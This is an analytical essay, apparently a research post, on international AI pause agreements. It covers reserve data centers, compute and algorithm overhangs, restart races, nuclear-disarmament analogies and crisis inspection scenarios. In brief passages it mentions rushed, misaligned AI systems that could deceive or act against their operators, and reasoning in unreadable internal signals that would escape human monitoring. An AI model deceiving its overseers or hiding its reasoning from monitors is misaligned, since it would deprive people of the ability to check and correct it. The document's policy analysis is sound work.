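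An AI reserve needs the same kind of promise. State B gains nothing by staying in the agreement if it thinks State A will restart regardless. The Soviet Union made this kind of complaint about the United States in its announcement of August 1961. The complaint may have been only an excuse, since the Soviet tests had clearly taken long preparation, but American work in Nevada made it easier to believe.

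Other researchers disagree about how useful latency is. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that a country is best placed to coerce a stronger one into concessions when its technology is at an intermediate level. With too little technology, it can't make a believable threat to build a bomb, and if it is too close to a bomb, it can't make a believable promise to stop. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), are more doubtful that latency brings security benefits and stress its drawbacks.

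If Volpe's argument carries over to AI, a shorter restart time would not always deter better, because a state that could resume frontier training within days might look as if it was about to leave. But the comparison is loose. These studies mostly deal with attacks, crises and concessions, not with whether one state's ability to rebuild keeps its rival in an agreement. Most of the countries studied had also never had the weapon in question, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would be stopping something they already do.

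### Why deterred exits are hard to see

It is easier to see when a reserve fails to deter an exit than when it succeeds. A government that considers leaving and decides against it has little reason to say so, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that was always content to stay. The Soviet Union's long membership of the 1963 treaty could be explained either way.

Comparing agreements with and without reserves wouldn't settle whether reserves encourage or deter exits, because governments are most likely to keep reserves against rivals they distrust. Those rivals may be more likely to leave anyway. Reserves could then appear to encourage exits even if they made exits less frequent.

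There are also too few cases to tell whether reserves make exits less likely. Suppose a reserve halves the chance of an exit over the life of an agreement, from 40 percent to 20 percent, which would be a large benefit. If we compared ten agreements with reserves to ten without, there would still be a 22 percent chance that the group with reserves had at least as many exits. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 80 agreements of each kind.

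Four cases can't show whether a reserve makes exit less likely, or by how much. Iran's case does show that being able to rebuild doesn't always prevent exit. The cases are better evidence on restart times, because measuring those doesn't require guessing what a rival would otherwise have done.

Government records can sometimes reveal an exit that didn't happen, and Ogle's book contains a possible example. In the summer of 1961, before the Soviet announcement, Congress and the military were pressing Kennedy to end the moratorium. A panel of scientists reported in early August that there was no urgent technical need to test. Kennedy then asked its members whether they would still want the United States to resume testing first if the Soviet Union had not been testing in secret and would respond to American underground tests by resuming its own in the atmosphere.

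John Foster, the head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, said yes, but Wolfgang Panofsky, the panel's chairman, and Norris Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, said no. Bradbury thought the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if the Soviets tested in the atmosphere while the Americans tested only underground. Kennedy decided to wait.

The Soviet ability to resume was one reason for this, but Kennedy also wanted to show the world that the United States had done everything possible to get a treaty. The restraint might not have lasted. That month he told the British prime minister in a letter that he had little hope of waiting much beyond the end of the year. The Soviet Union resumed first, so we don't know how long he would have waited.

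## How reserves on both sides shorten breakout times

We can work out how much harm reserves do when an agreement breaks down despite them, even without knowing how often they stop a side from leaving. The harm depends mainly on how long each side takes to restart and how fast it then advances.

### Four ways to hold reserves

The comparison below is a new calculation that uses assumed numbers, chosen for simplicity. Two equally advanced states have stopped frontier training. Restarting takes one month for a state with a reserve and twelve months for a state without one. One state, the leaver, announces its exit and begins to restart the same day. The other, the complier, stays in the agreement and takes a month to decide to restart too. Once training resumes, each state needs the same time, *D*, to reach the dangerous capability.

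| Who kept a reserve | Leaver resumes training | Complier resumes training | Who leads | First dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 12 | Month 13 | Leaver, by 1 month | Month 12 + *D* |
| Only the leaver | Month 1 | Month 13 | Leaver, by 12 months | Month 1 + *D* |
| Only the complier | Month 12 | Month 2 | Complier, by 10 months | Month 2 + *D* |
| Both | Month 1 | Month 2 | Leaver, by 1 month | Month 1 + *D* |

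The state that leaves gains a lead equal to the time the other state takes to decide to respond, plus the other state's restart time minus its own. States A and B had equal restart times, so the lead was just the month of deliberation. But the dangerous capability arrives 11 months sooner when both states hold reserves than when neither does.

Each state still wants a reserve, whether or not its rival has one. If the leaver has a reserve, the complier ends up 12 months behind without its own and one month behind with it. If the leaver has none, a reserve turns the complier's one-month deficit into a 10-month lead. The complier gains 11 months from its reserve in both cases, and so does the leaver from its own.

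The comparison also limits the case for reserves as a deterrent. A state considering leaving can expect a one-month lead whether both sides have reserves or neither does. Reserves on both sides therefore deter exit much better than a reserve on the leaver's side alone, but no better than having none on either side. They may deter it less well, since a leaver without a reserve has to spend a year rebuilding in plain view before it gains anything. However, neither state can easily check that the other has no reserve left.

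The complier has the most freedom when it alone has a reserve. Instead of restarting in month 2, it could spend most of a year trying to talk the leaver out of leaving, order the restart in month 11, and still begin training on the same day as its rival. If both sides have reserves, each month the complier spends on diplomacy before restarting puts it another month behind.

### What happens when chips pile up

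So far *D* has been held fixed, but it would shrink if both sides kept installing chips during the pause. Gan's response window shrinks for the same reason. An *overhang* is the chips and algorithms that accumulate unused under a limit and speed up development once the limit ends.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on agreements, has a formula for a single developer that pauses while its compute doubles every six months. With no pause, the developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Applying the formula to pauses of different lengths gives these results:

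| Length of pause | Development time after the pause | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 39.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the final milestone by only about five months, because after the pause the developer makes the same progress in less than two thirds of the time it would have taken without the pause.

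Forethought's calculation for Plan A rests on the same idea. In that calculation, an intelligence explosion runs 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* describes a software-driven intelligence explosion as a vast improvement in capabilities over months or years, mainly from using compute more efficiently. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes it from two slower processes, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them.

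Software-driven AI progress matters most after an exit because the party that leaves can start it with the chips it already has. Forethought estimates that better software alone could achieve as much as a ten-trillion-fold increase in compute before it reached its limits. Extra chips speed up the process by letting a developer run more AI researchers and experiments at once and train larger models.

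The factors of 25 and 600 combine two of the AI Futures Project's estimates. Compute would grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and mostly more slowly after that, which gives the two hundredfold increases. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, and a ten-thousandfold increase is four:

2033: 5 × 5 = 25

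2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or roughly 600

Development that would take a year with the chips of 2030 would take 365/25 = 14.6 days in 2033 and 365/625 = 0.58 days, or about 14 hours, in 2040. The 2040 figure is less certain, even if the fivefold estimate is right, because Forethought uses the middle of a range for growth after 2033. The ends of that range give speedups of about 200 and 1,400, which would shorten the year to between two days and six hours.

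The table puts these times into the four-way comparison. We assume that both sides have reserves, that a month has 30 days, and that *D* would be a year with 2030 chips.

| Year of exit | Development time | Leaver finishes | Complier resumes training | Complier finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 365 days | Day 395 | Day 60 | Day 425 |
| 2033 | 15 days | Day 45 | Day 60 | Day 75 |
| 2040 | 14 hours | Day 31 | Day 60 | Day 61 |

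The complier takes a month to decide in every row. In 2030 that month leaves it slightly behind, with most of a year to catch up or negotiate. In 2033 the leaver finishes two weeks before the complier's training begins. If the finished system gives its owner a decisive advantage, the complier loses because of the delay, even though its reserve worked as planned. By 2040 taking one day longer than the leaver to restart would make the complier lose, even if it decided at once.

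These figures assume that both sides keep all their chips when the agreement collapses. Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Plan A acknowledges this problem. Its main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would leave each side with only its older chips.

### Algorithms that nobody is using

The overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could keep researching new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would remain public, and Forethought expects that a party that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost instantly.

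*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unused software improvements as the largest overhang and the one developers would use up fastest. The speed is plausible because code can be copied in minutes, while chips take months to install. The size of the overhang depends on how much research the agreement allows. Scher and colleagues assume that research triples what developers can get out of each chip every year. If research continued at that pace for three years and nobody used the results, a party that left the agreement could get 27 times as much out of each chip, in addition to having more chips. Under those assumptions, 27 times is an upper limit, because the party would first have to test the banned methods at full scale, and some would work less well than expected.

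A simpler pause would leave an overhang too. The AI Futures Project considers a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that companies might generate training data to use once the rule ended, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

The complier can read published algorithms too, so they don't favor the leaver for long. As with reserves on both sides, both reach the dangerous capability sooner, and the leaver's head start still depends on how long the complier takes to respond.

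### More parties able to leave

Either state could leave a two-state agreement, and Plan A would deliberately increase the number of parties that could leave. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it lets several companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. That reduces the danger of one company or government dominating the rest. But as Forethought argues, more and more of these companies and countries would also acquire the chips and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion.

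The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the agreement to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. The total would be about 10,000 times as large as in 2030, so a country or company with 1 percent of it would have a hundred times as much compute as the entire world had when the agreement began.

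Even if each party is unlikely to leave an agreement, the chance that at least one does rises quickly with the number of parties. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaving within ten years and decides independently, the chance of at least one exit is about 10 percent with two parties and about 40 percent with ten. Real governments wouldn't decide independently, because a shared crisis might push several out at once, and one exit would give the others a reason to follow.

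A larger group might deter exit better, because a member that left would have to outrun all the others, and at least one of them would probably respond quickly. But if deterrence failed, the result would be a race among ten programs instead of two.

The United States would also lose much of its lead over China. It would go from having ten times as much compute as China to less than twice as much, and published algorithms would remove most of its research lead. Forethought worries that China would then be much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

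### Have other paused technologies caught up?

If overhangs are as powerful as these calculations suggest, we might expect to find them in the history of other technologies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, found none. Heninger examined technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips, and checked whether a technology that had stopped advancing while its input improved then caught up unusually fast.

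Land speed records came closest to catching up after a gap, but they caught up only partially. The fast growth didn't last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. The US Navy may have grown in a similar way after the lean years between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies did not. Heninger also distrusts the ship tonnage data and thinks a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

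That last point makes the Navy a poor test of overhang, but it is still relevant to leaving an AI agreement. A state would probably leave when relations were bad, and both sides would then spend heavily, as states do on their navies before a war. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 are a clearer example of a burst after a pause, although the number of tests doesn't show how fast the weapons improved.

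AI might behave differently, according to one reply on the AI Impacts blog. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI progress may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier training stopped.

Heninger's result is a good reason to doubt that pauses in general produce rapid catch-up, but a weaker reason to doubt it for Plan A. Under Plan A, governments would deliberately build far more computing capacity than they were allowed to use at full strength, and no technology in the study had a stockpile like that ready to use.

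### Is the fivefold figure right?

Small differences in this figure compound when compute increases a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold. The table shows how long a year's development would take using the fivefold figure, the lower figure in Gan's model, and a purely illustrative twofold figure.

| Speedup from ten times the compute | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
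| 3.2 times (Gan) | 37 days | 4 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |

A leaver with a month's head start finishes before the complier begins if development is more than 12 times as fast as in 2030. For an exit in 2033, that requires development to speed up at least 3.5 times for each tenfold increase in compute. Gan's estimate is slightly lower, so the complier would train for about a week before the leaver finished. For an exit in 2040, a speedup of 1.9 times is enough. Whether a month's delay is fatal therefore depends much more on the estimated speedup for an exit in 2033 than for one in 2040.

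A reader who replied to Forethought's essay raised a more basic objection, that some work can't go faster however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, the developer has to wait a week. Another reader argued that AI systems learn difficult new skills only when developers train the next model, and that this slow step cancels much of the advantage of faster thinking.

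The 2040 figure has a year's progress taking a single day. At 625 times the speed, the work that chips can accelerate takes 14 hours, which leaves ten hours for everything else. It is hard to believe that a year of AI research contains so little unavoidable waiting, so the one-day figure is probably much too short. If the waiting came to two months, an exit in 2040 would lead to the dangerous capability in about two months, and the complier would be training for half of that time. Even two months would leave a government little time to hesitate.

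Other shortages could slow a leaver down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labor and data as possible bottlenecks alongside several uses of compute. A pause that added only chips would speed up development less if some of the research still needed people. The need for people matters less if Scher is right that AI could be doing most or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect.

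Researchers also disagree about whether a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can make up for scarce compute with more research labor, including AI labor. Its main model finds that they can do so easily, so AI might accelerate its own development without many more chips. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The data are too limited to show which model is right. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, but acknowledges that others dispute this.

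If compute is the bottleneck, AI may not be able to set off an intelligence explosion with the chips available in 2030. This would make the overhang worse, because chips that accumulated during the pause could remove the bottleneck. The agreement's collapse would then set off an explosion that might never have happened otherwise.

### Speed, risk and safer methods

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the risk of each month spent running a dangerous model from the risk of each step up to a model that nobody has studied. A developer that resumes after a pause with more chips spends less time at every dangerous level, so faster development can lower the total risk if the risk of each step doesn't depend on speed. In the paper's example, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing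 in that year.

The result reverses if hurried steps are sufficiently riskier than slow ones. They probably would be after an exit, because each side would be tempted to skip tests if running them might mean losing the lead. The example also covers only one developer. It leaves out what a side that left the agreement might do to its rivals once it had a lead, and how little time other governments would have to intervene.

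The best argument for letting chips accumulate is that they allow safer methods. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words, which people can read and monitor. They might need less compute if they reasoned in internal numerical signals that nobody can read. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. With a hundred times as many chips, they would still have ten times as much effective compute as when they started.

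This benefit lasts as long as the agreement does. After an exit, the leaver could switch to the unsafe method and use its full hundredfold increase. By the fivefold rule, it would finish a year's development in 15 days. A complier that kept to the safe method would have only a tenfold increase and would need 73 days, so it would have to give up its safety margin to keep up.

Forethought accepts that the safety benefits might well outweigh the danger of a faster collapse, although it leans towards limiting chips first. The balance depends largely on how bad things would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times as fast could hardly make matters worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stockpiled chips could raise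 that risk greatly.

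## Races to rebuild and reserves mistaken for cheating

In the comparisons so far, one state announces that it will leave. Reserves could also start a race that neither state intended, if one mistook ordinary work at the other's data centers for a restart. Nuclear strategists have argued about this danger for decades, mostly by imagining a world that had abolished nuclear weapons but where people still knew how to build them.

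### Schell's case for deterrence without weapons

The idea goes back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. International bodies would run nuclear plants in many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory could expect other governments to seize theirs and build weapons too, according to Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*

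The journalist Jonathan Schell made the idea famous in *The Abolition* (1984). He pointed out that if one country cheated on nuclear disarmament, every other country could rearm too, because people can't unlearn how to build the weapons. The cheater would end up back in the standoff it had left, so it would have little reason to cheat. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence". Critics of disarmament saw the same lasting knowledge as a fatal problem, because it meant any country could cheat.

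Countries would get there in stages, first taking their missiles off alert and storing the warheads separately. Later they would dismantle the warheads, but keep nuclear material, factories and trained workers ready to rebuild them within weeks. A leader who wanted to start a nuclear war would then need weeks instead of minutes, which would leave time to stop it. The New Republic explains the plan with Schell's comparison to chess, in which skilled players stop once they can see how a game must end.

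Countries would keep to the agreement without a world police force because they knew that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage", in a line quoted by The New York Review of Books. The argument for AI reserves uses the same reasoning.

Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied to a reader in The New York Review of Books that a country that had given up all its nuclear weapons couldn't rearm in about a month. The American trouble with pits and Fogbank suggests that he was right, at least about complex modern warheads.

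Later writers called such reserves "virtual arsenals". George Perkovich and James Acton, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), distinguish a virtual arsenal, which a country could turn into weapons within weeks, from a "surge capability" that would take months. They think a virtual arsenal might deter cheating, make nuclear powers more willing to disarm, and reassure allies who might otherwise build weapons of their own. They are less sure that a surge capability would reassure allies.

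Christopher Ford, an American official who worked on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, said in 2007 that a world without them would have to deter cheating partly through the ability to rebuild them. He called this *countervailing reconstitution*, but came to doubt the idea after studying it more closely.

Ford distinguishes reserves a country keeps on purpose from those it has anyway because of its civilian industry. Chips that serve AI customers are the second kind.

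### How a race to rebuild could lead to war

The economist Thomas Schelling thought it was more useful to ask how many nuclear weapons a country could produce, and how soon, than whether it "has the bomb". Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that every former nuclear power would keep plans to rebuild quickly and would expect the others to carry out theirs when war seemed likely.

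The political scientist Charles Glaser raised a related problem in a 2008 paper, *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited*. A few more warheads make little difference when two countries have thousands each, but the first few might decide a war when neither has any. *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (Sagan 2009) describes the fear that a conventional war would set off a race to rearm, which the better-prepared government would win by using nuclear weapons first. Sagan wanted progress toward disarmament but accepted that its supporters had to answer this objection.

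A race to rebuild could begin before either side wanted war. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, points out that a country that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has to start earlier in a crisis. Its rival sees the work begin and starts too. Leaders must therefore decide whether to take an alarming step long before anyone can attack. This leaves them less time to think, although weapons that take longer to prepare are supposed to give them more.

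Whoever finished first would then be tempted to attack. Schelling thought the winner might bomb its enemy's laboratories and factories while it continued to build weapons. It might also threaten to bomb them unless the enemy let in inspectors to find and shut down its weapons program, or it might try to kill the enemy's leaders. In each case the winner could claim self-defense, since the enemy would soon have weapons too.

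A country wouldn't need nuclear weapons to attack a rival's reserve. An enemy has to find and destroy an armed submarine on patrol to stop it, but if the submarine is in port and its warheads are in pieces, the enemy could keep it out of action by hitting the assembly plant, the missile store, the loading crane or the port. Ford calls such places "showstopper" targets in *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability* (2011). Britain and France each concentrate their warhead work at a single site, and the United States has spent decades closing duplicate plants.

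Countries would respond by trying to rebuild faster. Ford expects them to design weapons for quick assembly and make some of the parts in advance. Those that fell behind might take unsafe shortcuts or hide a few finished weapons. Reserves would also decay at different rates, so one country might suddenly discover that its rival could rebuild much faster.

### Would dispersed or slower reserves be safer?

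Schell suggested that countries could move their weapons work to many sites once rearmament began. But inspectors would have to visit the original factories to check that nobody was already making weapons there, and an enemy could use what the inspectors learned to attack before the work moved. Perkovich and Acton consider this a serious weakness in the plan.

A country could instead put its factories in deep tunnels or build several of each. Ford doubts that tunnels would be enough, because a factory might survive an attack but be buried or cut off from the sites that store and load missiles. Protecting the whole chain would mean building a new weapons complex at enormous cost, even though countries were supposed to have given up nuclear weapons.

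Making every reserve equally slow would remove the advantage of the better-prepared side. Ford considers this "essentially impossible", because countries have different warheads, missiles and factories. Perkovich and Acton are more hopeful, and propose that nuclear powers jointly study what kinds of reserve they would tolerate in each other, instead of each working out only what would suit itself.

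Alex Bollfrass, then working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, a think tank, questioned whether the race would happen at all. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) argues that a handful of nuclear weapons can destroy cities but can't win wars, which end when armies face defeat. Countries that had agreed to disarm would presumably believe this. They would also have planned to respond to cheating with conventional forces, and would weigh the costs before they rearmed. Ford similarly acknowledges that the improved relations needed for abolition might make races to rebuild much less likely.

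In *The Power of Abolition* (2009), Schell wrote that if Russia broke an abolition agreement, the United States could do nothing to stop it except rearm. A year later, in The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he thought conventional forces would be enough and saw no need for elaborate plans to rebuild. The earlier view seems more realistic for a great power, and an AI agreement would have to deal with two.

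Neither Ford nor the British defense expert Michael Quinlan thought reserves should replace every nuclear weapon. Quinlan preferred a few countries with modest arsenals to a world where countries kept only the ability to rebuild them. But Ford thought reserves could help countries accept smaller arsenals, because the weapons they kept would protect them while they rebuilt. This suggests reserves may be safer under an AI agreement that slows development than under one that stops it. If both sides can still train fairly advanced models, a rival's first few weeks of faster progress matter less.

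### A crisis over reserve data centers

The strategists' objections can be tested on an invented AI crisis in 2033, when each side has reserve data centers and the agreement has let chips accumulate. Forethought estimates that a year of AI development at the 2030 pace would take about 15 days. In this scenario, State B needs 30 days to restart.

State A's satellites detect a sharp rise in heat from three of B's reserve sites. Some of B's AI services have also slowed. B says its engineers are testing new cooling equipment. If B is really restarting, it began four days ago and will have the dangerous capability on day 45. The table shows how long A can take to decide and still finish no later than B.

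| A's restart time | Last day for A to order a restart | Time left when A notices on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Day 10 | 6 days |
| 30 days | Day 0 | None, already 4 days late |
| 40 days | 10 days before B began | None, already 14 days late |

Only the state that can restart faster can wait for more information. If A needed 40 days to restart, it would have to begin before there was any evidence to see, as Ford warned.

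The deadlines would be the same in 2030, but they would matter much less. When its rival finished, a state ten days behind would have done 97 percent of the work if development took a year, but only a third if it took 15 days. Crises that force a decision within days are therefore mainly a danger of long agreements that let chips pile up.

A also has to decide how sure it must be. Gan's payoffs were 2.5 for each state if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for a state that waits while its rival advances. Suppose that B would respond to any restart by A. If A restarts, it gets 1.0 whether or not B was cheating. If A waits and *p* is the chance that B is restarting, it can expect:

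2.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.6 × *p*

This is more than 1.0 as long as *p* is below 79 percent, so A should wait unless it is almost 80 percent sure that B is restarting. If control over advanced AI were worth twice as much as Gan assumes, the threshold would be 57 percent.

These numbers support Bollfrass more than Schelling. They also show a benefit of reserves that the nuclear debate tends to neglect. If B had no reserve and couldn't respond, A would get 3.2 by restarting after a false alarm and only 2.5 from the pause, so it would do better to restart however weak the evidence was. B's reserve gives A a reason to be patient, and so does A's own reserve if it is fast enough for A to wait for inspectors and still catch up.

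### What inspectors could find out in time

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose B does something that looks like a restart twice a year for innocent reasons, and really restarts once every 20 years. Then about 2.4 percent of alarms are real. In a period of high tension, when a real restart is ten times as likely, the share rises to 20 percent.

A asks B to let inspectors in within two days. Suppose that a state that was restarting would refuse 90 percent of the time, and an innocent one 5 percent of the time, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets. B's answer then changes A's estimate a great deal:

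| Chance that B is restarting | Calm period | High tension |
|---|---|---|
| When A notices the activity | 2.4% | 20% |
| If B admits inspectors | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| If B refuses | 31% | 82% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for a wide range of rates. When tension is high, a refusal pushes A past the 79 percent threshold. If B refused only to protect its secrets, the two states would then be in a race that neither wanted. An agreement could reduce this risk by settling in advance what inspectors may see and how quickly B must admit them, so that B's leaders don't have to decide during the crisis.

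The calculation leaves out each side's fear of the other's fear. B knows that A has noticed the activity and may restart, so B might actually restart to protect itself, which would make A's suspicion correct. Schelling's "urge to preempt" comes largely from this kind of reasoning. The faster A could act, the less time B would have to prove its innocence.

Schelling mentioned another way out, in which both sides would negotiate a "rearmament agreement" during the crisis and build small arsenals under the inspections already in place for disarmament. A and B could similarly agree to resume training at the same limited pace, with inspectors still present. Both would lose the pause but avoid a crash program. They would need to draft most of the terms beforehand, because six days is very little time to negotiate.

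### Where AI differs from the bomb

Schelling's argument depends on the winner of the race to rebuild being able to attack without fear of retaliation, because nobody else has nuclear weapons yet. An AI agreement between the United States and China would leave both nuclear arsenals in place. A state ahead in AI would still risk nuclear war if it bombed its rival's data centers. That risk would be a weaker deterrent if advanced AI could find and disable the rival's nuclear forces, or if the leading state sabotaged data centers in ways that were hard to trace.

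A half-trained model is also much less useful than a half-built arsenal. The first few bombs can destroy a laboratory as soon as they are ready, but a government might need weeks of testing to learn what a new AI system could do. A rushed bomb might explode by accident, but a government that rushed an AI system might skip the tests that would reveal the system was *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Such a system could deceive the people who run it or act against them.

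Winning the race could therefore be dangerous for the winner. A government that understood this would be less tempted to rush or to give an untested system a task as important as attacking a rival. But it might not trust its rival to be equally careful, and Ford's warning about unsafe shortcuts would then apply to both sides.

It is also harder to tell when an AI race has been won than when a nuclear one has. A government knows when it has a working warhead, but it might not know whether its newest model is good enough to give it a decisive advantage, or whether its rival has something better. This uncertainty could make an attack seem too risky, or it could lead a government that is ahead to keep racing.

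Data centers are good targets, as Ford would expect, because they are large and need a steady supply of power and cooling. An attacker could disable one by hitting its substation. Inspections would reveal less than Schell's critics feared, however, because satellites can already find the largest sites. Spreading the chips over many sites would protect them but make them harder to use for a large training run.

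Ford also objected that using the threat of rebuilding to deter cheating assumes some country wants nuclear weapons for a purpose other than matching a rival's. A country that feared invasion by a stronger neighbor, for example, might build them even if others did the same. This objection applies more strongly to advanced AI, which has many more such uses, so more governments might prefer a race to a pause.

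### A threat that needs a promise

A's reserve keeps B in the agreement only if B also trusts A not to restart while B stays. This trust is called *assurance*.

The earlier calculation also shows how much assurance B needs that A won't restart unprovoked. If A is certain to answer B's exit in time, B does better to stay as long as it thinks the chance of an unprovoked restart is below 79 percent. If A has an even chance of answering in time, that limit falls to 50 percent. If A's chance of answering in time is about a third, B has no reason to stay even if it trusts A completely. A state with a weak reserve therefore needs to be more trustworthy than one with a strong reserve.

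Many of the things that strengthen the threat also weaken the promise. If A kept a full team of researchers on standby, rehearsed a restart twice a year and prepared a training run that needed only a final order, B would have no doubt that A could restart, but would wonder why A was so eager to be ready. A could make the promise easier to believe by publishing the conditions under which it would restart, and by putting its reserve chips under seals that it couldn't break unnoticed.

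### The Soviet Union's secret reserve

A secret reserve neither deters a rival nor reassures it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. It then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories.

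Several of the factories were *mobilization plants*, which stood by or made civilian products in peacetime and had orders to switch to mass-producing weapons if war seemed likely. One of the largest, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in under a year, according to Ken Alibek, who had run it. The Soviet Union didn't need to store weapons in such quantities if it could produce them when war approached.

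The plants couldn't deter Western governments, which knew little about the program until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The discovery damaged trust in the treaty. A plant that can grow anthrax uses much of the same equipment as one that makes vaccines or pesticides, so Western governments had reason to wonder about other civilian factories. Russia has never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the United States still doubts that the program has ended.

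Soviet officials had justified their program partly by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when a tour of former American weapons sites convinced him that the United States had really stopped. He defected the next year. Similar visits in the 1970s might have weakened the case for the program, though military officials with a stake in it might have ignored the visitors' reports.

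An AI data center with secret orders to switch to frontier training would be a mobilization plant of this kind. The same data center could be a lawful reserve if both sides had agreed to it and inspectors knew its purpose.

### What an agreement could ask states to declare

States could reduce suspicion by declaring their reserves. Each would list its chips, data centers and frontier researchers, and inspectors would compare the lists with what they found. However, inspectors could miss things that are easy to hide. Schelling noted that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of a refrigerator, and he thought that only a whistleblower was likely to reveal it. A stored AI model would be even easier to hide, but a state would need a great many chips to make much use of it.

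Chips in sealed storage are the easiest part of a reserve to check. Nobody has an innocent reason to break the seals without telling the inspectors, so a broken seal is a much better warning than a rise in heat or power use. Chips that serve customers cost less to keep in reserve, but they would produce more false alarms, because their use varies from day to day and companies move them for ordinary business reasons. A government that worried about accidental races might pay for storage.

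Research is the hardest part to inspect. An agreement could limit how many people each company employs on frontier models, require those employees to register, and protect those who report violations. But a company could give its researchers other job titles or move them to permitted safety work. Inspectors who read their code might not be able to tell whether a method was meant to make a model safer or more capable, and some methods do both.

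Perkovich and Acton discuss the same problem with former nuclear weapons workers. They suggest that inspectors could follow what the scientists publish, but this would miss the technicians, who publish very little. Closer monitoring would conflict with the workers' privacy. Perkovich and Acton take some comfort in knowing that practical skills die out if older workers don't train replacements, so the problem might fade within a generation. For AI, it might never fade if stored models can do the research.

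Inspectors would therefore learn more by watching chips than by watching researchers. A state might still have a larger research reserve than it declared, and its rival would have to allow for that when estimating how fast the state could restart.

### The people who run the reserve

Governments would rely on the people running their reserves for advice. Perkovich and Acton expect nuclear weapons laboratories to press for large facilities and staffs "whatever the strategic pros and cons". Opposition politicians could add to the pressure by accusing a government with a small reserve of leaving the country defenseless. Perkovich and Acton note that South Africa, the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself, did so in secret.

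AI companies would have a stronger interest in a restart than the weapons laboratories had, because they could sell the results. Their engineers would also be among the few people able to judge whether activity at a rival's data center looked like a restart. A company could exaggerate the danger deliberately or in good faith, since people who spend years preparing for a rival's exit may come to expect one. Governments could reduce this bias by assigning the assessment to a separate agency with its own technical staff and no role in running the reserve.

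Ford worries about the opposite problem, that an unused reserve will lose its funding, as the American one for atmospheric tests did. Democracies may let their reserves decay faster than dictatorships do. Officials defending a reserve's budget would then have good reason to keep reminding their leaders of the threat. A democracy might need those reminders to keep its reserve working, but they would also make it harder for its leaders to stay calm after a false alarm.

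## Plan A: stored chips kept, newer chips destroyed

A small reserve of old chips is less dangerous than a large reserve of new ones, whether a rival has really left the agreement or only appears to have. Plan A would let the world build an enormous stock of AI chips, but governments would destroy nearly all of it if the agreement collapsed. Each side would fall back on its cold storage, a reserve about as large as its stock before the deal.

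The plan takes the form of a story about the years 2027 to 2040, which its authors present in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips and pause training. Development resumes the next year under joint rules, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The authors put the chance of governments actually doing this at between 3 and 15 percent, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

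Under the joint rules, AI would improve mainly through more computing power. Governments would restrict the use of new algorithms because they can't recall an algorithm once it is published, whereas they can switch off a data center. The drawback is the overhang of computing power, which would make an intelligence explosion far faster if the deal collapsed.

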